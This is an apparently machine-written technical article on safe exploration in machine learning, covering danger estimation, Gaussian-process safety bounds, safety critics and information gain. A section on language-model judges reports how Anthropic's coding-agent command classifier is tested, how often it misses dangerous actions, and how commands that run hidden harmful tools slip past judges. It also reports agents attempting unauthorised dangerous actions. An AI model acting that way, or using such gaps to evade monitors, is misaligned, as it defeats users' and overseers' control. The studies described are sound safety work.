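# Choosing exploration by estimated danger and expected information gain

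## What the method does, shown on four candidate actions

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of letting a system try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results without doing harm. One family of methods predicts how likely each possible next action is to cause harm and how much its result would teach the system. The system then discards the actions that look too dangerous and tries the most informative of the rest. Engineers have tested such methods on combustion engines, and roboticists have tested them on machines that keep learning while they run.

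### Why trial and error is not enough

A learning system has to explore, which means trying actions to learn from their results. If it only repeats the action that has worked best so far, it may never find a better one. A simple remedy, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-known action the rest of the time. Random actions lose a few points in a video game, but according to the same text, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world.

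*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Its recurring example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules don't separate safe experiments from dangerous ones, because they either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. Designers can sometimes prevent disasters by hand-coding a safe response, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list them all for a system running a power grid. They also thought that danger can often be predicted from very little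 knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs no expertise to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all theory of learning by trial and error assumes the learner can recover from any mistake, either because losses are bounded or because the environment resets. They studied a learner that can act or abstain in each round. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and losses may grow as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone.

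*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to approach the best achievable performance in every environment a computer could simulate. It proves that such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, and that the agent rules out no computable environment in advance. A designer can change the second condition by building in some prior knowledge.

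Some prior knowledge is necessary. Liaw and Plaut recall the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one of two actions is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no algorithm can do better than guess. These methods usually avoid this problem by assuming that at least one action is known to be safe from the start (the safe seed) and that similar actions have similar results.

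### Harm, margins and uncertainty

Harm here means any outcome that the designers have declared unacceptable. They have to declare it before a system can predict it, and in engineering they usually do so by setting a limit on something measurable. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a high-pressure fuel-injection system in which the pressure must stay below a critical value. The safety margin is the critical pressure minus the pressure reached, so a margin of zero or above is safe and a negative margin is harmful. A margin is more useful to a learner than a record of which trials were safe, because a run that ends with very little margin left gives a warning without causing harm.

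Before a trial, the system does not know the margin, so it assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. The probabilities it assigns after taking its data into account are its posterior. The usual way to compute a posterior is with a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown function that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, 2024) formally defines a Gaussian process as a probability distribution over functions such that the values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It is determined by a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input before there are any data, and a covariance function, which describes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. In the common squared exponential form, the correlation between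 the values at two inputs falls smoothly as the distance between them grows. It is about 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, a setting that the system normally fits to the data. The covariance function expresses the assumption that similar actions have similar results, which lets the system use a measurement at one speed or pressure to predict the result at another that nobody has tried.

Uncertainty about a result can be aleatoric, which comes from chance, or epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric uncertainty, because studying the coin further will not settle the next toss. Someone who knows no Swahili may feel just as uncertain about whether "kichwa" means head or tail,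 but this uncertainty is epistemic, because they can look it up in a dictionary. Exploration is worth its risks only when it can reduce epistemic uncertainty. However, the division is less clear than it sounds, because researchers have attached several different mathematical quantities to each term, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

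### The loop

With these terms in place, the method is short enough to write out in full.

1. Propose a set of candidate actions.
2. Estimate the danger of each, as a probability of harm or as a cautious lower limit on its margin.
3. Estimate the information gain of each, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about a stated question once the result is in.
4. Discard every candidate that fails the danger test.
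5. Choose the most informative candidate that remains.
6. Carry it out and observe the result.
7. Update the model and go back to the start.

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) developed an early version of the method in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, with combustion engines and gas turbines in mind. They used one Gaussian process to sort inputs into safe and unsafe regions, and used entropy, a measure of spread, to choose the next point to measure. Tebbe and colleagues choose the input x with the largest σ(x), subject to P_unsafe(x) ≤ α. Here σ(x) is the model's standard deviation at x, which stands in for information, and α is the harm threshold, the highest estimated probability of harm at which an action is allowed.

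This formula rejects any candidate action whose estimated danger is above the threshold, regardless of its expected information gain. Some other methods trade the two scores against each other.

Recent work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards over long sequences of actions, is likewise bold about seeking information and cautious about harm. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) confines an agent to states whose most pessimistic safety estimate meets a fixed threshold. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore optimistically but hand control to an older, conservative policy when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches a set budget. They tolerate poor performance during training but require the agent to stay within the budget in every episode.

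The system needs a fallback because there may be rounds in which no candidate passes. It can then repeat a familiar action or do nothing. In Liaw and Plaut's model, however, a learner that abstains does not find out what acting would have led to.

### Four speeds for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm swings a part across a bench and has to stop at a mark. It always overshoots a little, and the designers count any overshoot of more than 3 centimetres as harmful, because the arm could then hit whatever is beyond the mark. The safety margin is 3 centimetres minus the overshoot. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui and colleagues, 2015) gives robot control as an example of this kind of problem, because some settings physically damage the machine.

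The arm can try four speeds, from A (slowest) to D (fastest). Most of its earlier runs were slow, so its model predicts a smaller margin at higher speeds, with more uncertainty. Each margin measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Speed | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations | Probability of harm | Information gain (nats) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
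| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.00003 | 0.35 | yes |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.45 | yes |
| C | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.067 | 0.63 | no |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.31 | 0.80 | no |

The probability of harm is the share of the predicted distribution that lies below zero. For speed C, the mean of 1.2 is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so 6.7 per cent of a normal distribution lies below zero. For D, the mean is only half a standard deviation above zero, so the probability of harm is 31 per cent.

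The information gain measures how much one measurement at a given speed would reduce uncertainty about the margin at that speed only. It depends on how large the model's standard deviation is relative to the measurement noise. It is expressed in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The standard deviations in the table are epistemic, so more runs would shrink them, while the noise of 0.5 is aleatoric and stays the same however often the arm runs.

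The danger test in this example requires the mean minus two standard deviations to be at least zero. The two is called the confidence multiplier. If the distribution is normal, an action that passes has a probability of at least 0.977 of being safe, the level Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer used in their experiments. Speeds A and B pass, so they form the current safe set. The expected information gain is 0.45 nats for B and 0.35 for A, so the arm runs at speed B.

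### The informative actions are the doubtful ones

A system that chose only by information gain would pick D, gaining 0.35 nats more than B offers at about fifty times the probability of harm. In a Gaussian process with equal noise everywhere, the information gain at an input rises with the standard deviation there, so ranking the speeds by information gain is the same as ranking them by how uncertain the model is about their danger. A larger standard deviation also lowers a candidate's cautious margin. Speed C, with an expected margin of 1.2, fails at its standard deviation of 0.8 but would just pass at 0.6.

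Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer caution that the 97.7 per cent safety figure applies to a point drawn independently at random. The algorithm instead picks points for their informativeness, and such points may be unsafe more often. In their experiments, the share of safe measurements still stayed above 95 per cent.

The method can make progress because a permitted trial can give information about a forbidden one. If the run at B gives a measured margin of 1.8, better than the expected 1.5, the model combines the measurement with its earlier estimate for B, giving a new mean of 1.68 and a standard deviation of 0.38. If the model also treats the margins at B and C as correlated at 0.8, the same measurement raises the mean for C from 1.2 to 1.39 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.63. C's mean minus two standard deviations is then 0.13, and its probability of harm drops to about 0.014. C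 therefore enters the safe set, while D stays outside it whatever its correlation with B. C is also the most informative speed in the set, at 0.48 nats, so the arm tries it next.

If the run at B had given a disappointing 1.2, the mean for C would have fallen to 1.01, and C would have stayed forbidden. The standard deviation for C would still have shrunk by the same amount, because in a Gaussian process with fixed settings it depends on which inputs the system has measured, not on the results.

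Learning the model and widening the safe set are therefore hard to separate, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues explicitly against treating them as separate tasks. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) combines them when choosing actions. Starting from a safe seed, the system picks the permitted trial that gives the most information about the safety of settings outside the safe set.

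All of this depends on the correlation between B and C. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with no such correlation. All the data come from one setting, where the results are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the result at a second setting. More data from the first setting never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation at the second removes it. If a danger test forbids the second setting because of that uncertainty, the system can never collect the observation that would lift the ban. The arm would be in the same position if its model treated B and C as uncorrelated, because the standard deviation for C would still be 0.8 after a thousand runs at B.

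## Estimating how dangerous an untried action is

An estimate of an untried action's danger has to come from indirect evidence, such as measurements of similar actions, a record of past failures, a learned model's forecast, or a language model's assessment of a proposed command. Engineers have built estimators on all four, and each depends on assumptions that the designers have to supply.

### A lower bound from similar actions

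Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone by trying settings on the real vehicle. Their method gives each safety requirement its own margin, and a setting must meet every requirement. For a robot that must not hit an obstacle, the margin can be its smallest distance from the obstacle during the run.

From the margins measured so far, a Gaussian process computes a mean and a variance for any other action x, which Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write as follows:

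μₙ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_ν² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_ν² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here m is the mean before any data, y lists the measured margins, and σ_ν² is the variance of the measurement noise. The vector k(x) lists the covariance between x and each tried action. The matrix K holds the covariances among the tried actions, and I is the identity matrix.

In the robot arm example, the first formula uses a measurement at one speed to update the prediction for another. After a run at speed B, the mean for speed C changes by 0.63 times the difference between the measured and expected margins at B. This factor is the covariance of B and C (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384) divided by the variance of a measurement at B (0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61). A measurement 0.3 above the expected margin at B therefore raised the mean for C by 0.19.

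The mean and standard deviation then determine the safe set, which Bottero and colleagues define after n measurements as

Sₙ = {x : μₙ(x) − βₙ σₙ(x) ≥ 0} ∪ Sₙ₋₁

The second part means that an action stays in the set once it has entered, even if later data lower its bound. The arm's confidence multiplier of 2 is enough only for one action considered alone. A guarantee for every action in every round needs a larger multiplier, and Bottero and colleagues use

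βₙ = B + R √(2(ln(e/δ) + γₙ))

In this formula, B limits how large and how irregular the true function can be, R limits the noise, and γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give. With this multiplier, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every action in the safe set is safe in every round. For example, if B = 2, R = 0.5, γₙ = 2 and the failure probability δ is 1 per cent, the multiplier is 3.95, and only A of the arm's four speeds still passes, with a bound of 0.025.

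The guarantee holds only if the covariance function suits the true margin and if B and R are large enough. Designers have to assume a value for B, because it is a property of the function they are trying to learn. They also need a safe seed, because before any data, a model with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere gives every action a lower bound of −β, so no action passes the safety test. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that roboticists can often get a safe but poorly performing starting point from a simulation or knowledge of the machine.

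### Networks that learn from past failures

A walking robot chooses an action many times a second, in situations that rarely repeat exactly. For such systems, researchers often train a neural network called a safety critic. It takes in the current state and a proposed action, and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure. The training labels can be as simple as one bit per step, recording whether the robot has failed.

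The network learns by comparing neighbouring steps. If a step leads straight to a failure, its target value is 1. Otherwise, its target is the network's own estimate for the following step, slightly discounted. A failure therefore first raises the estimate for the step just before it, and over many updates the increase spreads back to earlier steps.

Such a network can be badly wrong about actions it has no data on. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this by training the critic to overestimate danger. They add a term to the training objective that raises estimates for actions the robot's current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The two effects largely cancel for actions in both groups, so the estimated danger rises mainly when the policy moves towards actions that aren't in the data.

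During training the robot draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's estimate is at most ε, where

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

Here χ is the failure rate the designers accept per episode, V is the average failure rate in the previous round of training, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, χ is 10 per cent and the robot failed in 6 per cent of recent episodes, the threshold is 0.0004. If the robot failed in more than 10 per cent of them, the threshold falls below zero and no action can pass. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes, executes the one with the lowest estimate.

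Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported failure rates up to 50 per cent lower than those of earlier methods on five simulated robot control tasks. A critic that learns only from a failure signal, with no earlier data, needs some failures to learn from, and they call zero failures impossible in that setting. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update, but one term in it contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so unless the rest of the term is tiny, the bound can exceed 1 and give no information about the probability.

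Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues published in the same period, avoids some of these early failures by first training the critic on failures from previously collected data. It also trains a second policy solely to get the robot out of danger. When the critic's estimate of a proposed action's danger is too high, this recovery policy acts instead, much like the fallback policy of Wendl and colleagues.

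A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for something else to take over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares its critic with an existing failure predictor called SafeFall. The two were about equally accurate in most cases, but the new critic predicted failures earlier. On flat terrain it predicted them 29.98 steps ahead on average, compared with 12.08 for SafeFall. On uneven terrain the averages were 24.83 and 16.83 steps.

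*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) describes a system that learns an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, instead of a single estimate. The bound comes from a barrier function, which has low values in starting states, high values in unsafe ones, and an expected value that falls at every step. If such a function is never negative, starts at 0.05 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5 per cent. The system replaces any action that would break these conditions. It learns the barrier from the same exploration that the barrier is meant to protect, so its guarantees are weakest at the start.

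### Why there are few examples of harm

All of these predictors need examples of harm, and a reasonably safe system produces few. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 tries, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 tries will include no harm. A run of 1,000 harmless tries rules out only harm rates above about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A good danger test makes the shortage worse because it screens out the actions that would have produced examples.

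Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a model to check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools. They judged real unsafe runs too rare to train on, so they generated artificial ones. Their program writes a run in which the agent takes a harmful action at a marked step. It then creates a safe version by keeping everything before that step and rewriting the rest so that the agent either refuses or finds a safe alternative. Because both versions share the same history, the checking model has to learn from the action itself.

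Artificial examples can cover only the dangers someone has thought to generate. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by training on two sources of risk and testing on six others. Accuracy on the six was 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent after training on all eight and 49.6 per cent with no such training. The result is encouraging, although the artificial test cases and the training data drew on the same list of risks.

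Some harm also never appears in the record of an agent's actions. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia and Neekhra (2026) used language models to look for harm after agents had finished their tasks. In two test environments, a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions found 53 per cent of the confirmed harms. Combining its findings with those of a judge that inspected the changed environment raised this to 94 per cent. If a team labelled its training data with the first judge alone, it would label almost half of the harmful runs as safe, and a predictor trained on those labels would underestimate danger.

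### Disagreement between world models

A world model predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. A system can use it to estimate the margin of an action it has never tried, but the model's predictions may be wrong for unfamiliar actions, with no sign of the error. A common remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, because the data constrain all the models, but can differ elsewhere. The spread between the predictions serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

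Suppose five models predict margins of 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for an action. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.39. One rule subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, which leaves 0.22, so the action passes. Another rule uses only the lowest prediction, which here is 0.3.

This calculation leaves out chance. If the result of the action also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total variance is 0.152 + 0.16 = 0.312, and the total standard deviation is 0.56. The mean minus two standard deviations is now −0.12, so the action fails. The danger estimate should include both chance and lack of knowledge, because either can lead to harm.

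The margin is sound only if the true result usually lies within the spread of the predictions. Five networks with the same design and the same data can all make the same mistake, so that their predictions are close together but wrong. Adding more networks of the same kind does not fix this.

When there are few states, a system can count visits instead of comparing models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of each possible transition as an interval, which is wider for states with fewer visits. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to build such intervals, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 0.43 on either side of the estimate after 10 visits and 0.04 after 1,000. If none of the 10 visits led to harm, the true probability of harm could still be as high as 0.43.

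In most of the test environments, this method led to about as many safety violations as an "oracle" shield, the ideal case used for comparison. As a side effect, profitable states appeared safer than states the system had hardly explored, because it visited the profitable ones more often, which narrowed their intervals.

### Language models as judges of harm

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a computer. A command is text and has no obvious scale for measuring its safety margin, so developers often ask a language model whether a proposed command should run.

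Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge of this kind for the company's coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. A fast first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the command, the same model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision.

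Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted a dangerous action that the user had not authorised. The first check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. With both checks, the judge blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

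There were only 52 dangerous cases because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice and label it. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also tested the judge on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the judge blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, missing 11 per cent. All these figures come from the company that makes the product, and they show how much the miss rate depends on the choice of test cases.

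The rarity of harm also affects how likely a blocked action is to be dangerous. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge has the error rates that Anthropic measured. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Only about one blocked action in six would be dangerous, even though the judge blocks a very small share of harmless actions.

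Other judges make very different trade-offs. Zheng and colleagues measured four of them on the same data:

| Judge | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 1.2% | 73.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 3.6% | 57.7% |
| TS-Guard | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.8% | 1.1% |

AgentDoG misses almost no unsafe actions, but it flags so many safe ones that an agent under its control could do little work. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model not trained for this task, flags few actions and misses most of the unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues trained their own judge to balance these two errors by giving more weight during training to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it was currently judging less accurately. It missed 13.6 per cent of unsafe actions and flagged 21.6 per cent of safe ones.

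Stricter settings cannot make up for information the judge lacks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool with a hidden harmful function. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard blocked the command in 8.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 8.8 per cent of the safe twins, so its decisions did not distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones. A stricter judge that read the whole conversation still blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, and 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

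Wu and colleagues then had the model predict the command's effects from the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the judge still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins because the predictions left uncertainty. The share of twins blocked fell to 1.0 per cent only when the judge received a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the project.

### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. Of the actions it gives a 5 per cent probability of harm, 5 per cent should cause harm. In symbols, P(harm | estimate = p) = p for every p. If a Gaussian process is calibrated, the true margin should fall more than two standard deviations below the predicted mean about 2.3 per cent of the time.

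Calibration matters because the danger test compares the estimate with a fixed harm threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent and the estimates are half what they should be, the system allows actions with a 2 per cent chance of harm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately make their critic overestimate danger. This is safer, but an output of 0.02 from the critic no longer means a 2 per cent chance of failure.

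An estimator can be calibrated and still be useless for finding danger. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible actions, ten cause harm half the time and the other 990 never do. A calibrated estimator that cannot tell the two groups apart gives every action a 0.5 per cent probability of harm, which is the average rate across all 1,000.

| Actions | Number | True probability of harm | Estimate | Harms predicted if each is tried once | Harms expected if each is tried once |
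|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 990 | 0% | 0.5% | 4.95 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |

The estimator predicts the right total and is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 0.5 per cent of the actions it rates at 0.5 per cent would cause harm. Yet a harm threshold of 1 per cent allows all ten dangerous actions, each of which is 100 times as dangerous as estimated.

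Exploration makes this worse, because the system picks trials for the information they should provide. If the ten dangerous actions are also the least familiar, the system may try them first, and about five of them will cause harm. Designers therefore need to know whether the estimates are accurate for the actions the system is likely to choose.

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated estimator by comparing its scores with results on separate data and adjusting the scores to match. This usually leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and it cannot distinguish between two actions that have the same score. A judge given only text must give the same score to each of Wu and colleagues' dangerous commands and its safe counterpart. With equal numbers of each, the best calibrated estimate it could give is 50 per cent for every command.

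The judges in these tests also made yes-or-no decisions, and a model's stated confidence in a decision is not a probability of harm. Even when researchers can check a system's predictions against outcomes, the two may agree only loosely. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains simulated humanoids with only a one-bit failure signal and compares predicted survival with observed survival time. The two rose and fell together during training, which suggests that the predictions can be used to distinguish better behaviour from worse, but doesn't establish that a predicted 1 per cent risk of failure is really 1 per cent.

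Checking a small estimated probability of harm takes many trials. Suppose an estimator gives each of 300 actions a 1 per cent probability of harm. About three should cause harm if the estimate is right, and about six if the true probability is 2 per cent. But chance produces six or more harms about 8 per cent of the time when the true probability is 1 per cent, and three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time when it is 2 per cent. Even 300 trials, several of which cause real harm, may therefore not show whether the estimate is off by a factor of two.

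## Measuring what an action would teach

The robot arm chose speed B because the expected information gain was 0.45 nats for a run at B and only 0.35 for a run at A. Both figures come from a short formula for how much one measurement reduces uncertainty. They depend on which question the system is trying to answer, so changing the question can change which action is most informative.

### Entropy and information gain

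Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a question. When the question has a fixed list of possible answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of an answer, and Σ sums over all the answers. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The entropy falls to 0.056 nats if one of the two answers has a probability of 99 per cent, and to zero if one is certain.

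The information gain of an action is the entropy of the answer before the action minus its average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability. This is the mutual information between the result and the answer.

A safety margin can take any value, so its entropy needs a different formula. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is

H = ½ ln(2πe σ²)

The mean does not appear, because moving a distribution up or down does not make it any wider.

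Now suppose the system measures the margin once, with noise of variance σ_ν². For normal distributions the inverses of the variances add up, so the variance v after the measurement satisfies

1/v = 1/σ² + 1/σ_ν²

The entropy falls from ½ ln(2πe σ²) to ½ ln(2πe v). The constants cancel, which leaves

gain = ½ ln(σ²/v) = ½ ln(1 + σ²/σ_ν²)

Bottero and colleagues use the same expression in their proofs. At speed B the variance is 0.36 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the gain is ½ ln 2.44, or 0.45 nats. The formula also reproduces the other values in the arm's table: ½ ln 2 = 0.35 for A, ½ ln 3.56 = 0.63 for C and ½ ln 5 = 0.80 for D.

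A gain of 0.69 nats halves the standard deviation. Each repeat of the same measurement adds less information. At B, the second run would add 0.23 nats and the third 0.16.

### The noisy TV

Rewarding a learner for surprising results does not reliably reward it for learning. The surprise of a result is −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave it beforehand. Surprise and information gain often rise together, and a result the learner predicted perfectly teaches it nothing, but a very surprising result can also teach it nothing.

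The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. Suppose it picks each picture from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the system already assigns each a probability of 1/1,000. Every picture then has a surprise of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the system watches. The information gain is zero, because no picture helps to predict the next one or anything else. A system that chooses actions for their surprise may therefore watch the screen forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

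The gain can also be written in a way that shows what goes wrong:

gain = (uncertainty about the result) − (uncertainty about the result that would remain if the system knew the answer)

The first term is the average surprise, and the second is the part of it that comes from chance. For the television both terms are 6.9 nats, so the difference is zero. For the arm at speed B, a measurement has a total variance of 0.61, of which 0.25 is noise, so the difference is ½ ln(0.61/0.25), which is again 0.45 nats.

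A faulty sensor can cause the same problem as the television. Suppose it raised the standard deviation of the noise at speed A from 0.5 to 5. The expected squared prediction error at A would rise to 25.25, compared with 0.61 at B, so a rule that rewarded prediction error would always choose A. Yet each run at A would yield only 0.005 nats of information about A's margin.

### Curiosity bonuses

In reinforcement learning, designers can add a reward for exploring, often called a curiosity bonus, to the reward for the task. In a well-known version that Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent earns a bonus for errors in predicting learned features of the image instead of raw pixels. Using learned features filters out randomness that has nothing to do with the agent, such as moving leaves, but not randomness that the agent can set off, for example by changing the channel on a television.

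VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) came closer to measuring information gain. Its world model is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, and the bonus measures how much each new observation changes that distribution. On a random screen, the distribution soon stops changing, so the bonus fades. However, VIME calculates the bonus after the agent has acted, and a system that must choose among risky actions needs an estimate beforehand.

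Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) estimates the information gain from an action before taking it. An ensemble of models predicts the results of possible actions, and the method favours actions for which the predictions differ. Once the models have been trained on enough random pictures from a screen, they all predict roughly the average picture. Their predictions are wrong every time but similar to one another, so watching the screen earns almost no bonus.

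Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, apply a related idea to robots that have to find something out of sight. Their world model takes a random input along with the recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions. Running it ten times with different random inputs gives ten possible futures, each a list of d numbers that summarises what the robot would see. The uncertainty score U is the variance across the ten futures, averaged over the d numbers. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

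(sum of squared distances between the predicted futures and the goal) − w U

where w sets how much uncertainty is worth. With w at zero, the robot only tries to reach the goal.

Feng and colleagues tested this in simulated kitchens, where the robot had to drive to an object such as a fridge. Over 60 episodes per method, LeWorldModel, which predicts a single future, succeeded in 45.0 per cent. One version of the new model, which predicts several futures, succeeded in 71.7 per cent without the bonus for seeking uncertainty and 80.0 per cent with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting several futures, and a smaller part from the bonus.

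The bonus helped most when the goal was hidden at the start:

| Share of the goal visible at the start | LeWorldModel | New model, no bonus | New model, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The groups are small, and Feng and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. But the pattern makes sense, because a robot that can already see the fridge gains nothing by looking elsewhere.

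The ten futures come from one model, whereas Plan2Explore uses several separately trained models. Feng and colleagues treat the random input as the unknown fact the robot is trying to discover. Once that input is fixed, the model's prediction is fixed too, so their formula subtracts nothing for chance, and U includes all the uncertainty about the future. This does little harm in a kitchen where the main unknown is the position of the fridge, because the robot can find the fridge by looking. But a television showing random pictures would also produce very different futures, and the robot would earn a bonus for facing it.

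### What the information is about

Information gain is always about a particular question. In Plan2Explore and EpicWorldModel, the question is what will happen next in the world. In other systems, it is which action earns the most reward. A system that explores under a danger test also needs information about which forbidden actions are safe, and answering the other two questions may not help with that.

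Bottero and colleagues show this with a search for a machine's best setting. An existing method, Max-value Entropy Search, takes whichever measurement is most informative about the highest value the machine can reach. They restricted it to the safe set, the settings already identified as safe, in an example where the best safe setting lay beyond the set's right-hand edge. Performance near that edge was poor, so measurements there scored low on the method's criterion. It kept returning to the left-hand edge and never identified the region beyond the right-hand edge as safe.

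They also ran the confined method on two kinds of randomly generated problems, 50 of each. When the same function determined both performance and the safety margin, the method did about as well as those designed to expand the safe set, because high performance and large margins went together. When performance and the safety margin were determined by independent functions, it did very poorly.

Even learning about safety margins can be a poor use of trials. If the arm's margin at A is almost certainly between 1 and 3, measuring it more precisely gives information about the margin but changes no decision, because A is safe throughout that range.

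### Information about which actions are safe

Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration, the method that Bottero and colleagues developed, replaces the question "how large is the margin?" with the question "is it at least zero?" For any action z, whether or not the system may try it, they define an indicator

Ψ(z) = 1 if the margin at z is zero or above, and 0 otherwise

The model's probability that z is harmful is p(z) = Φ(−μ(z)/σ(z)), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Since Ψ has only two values, its entropy is

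H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

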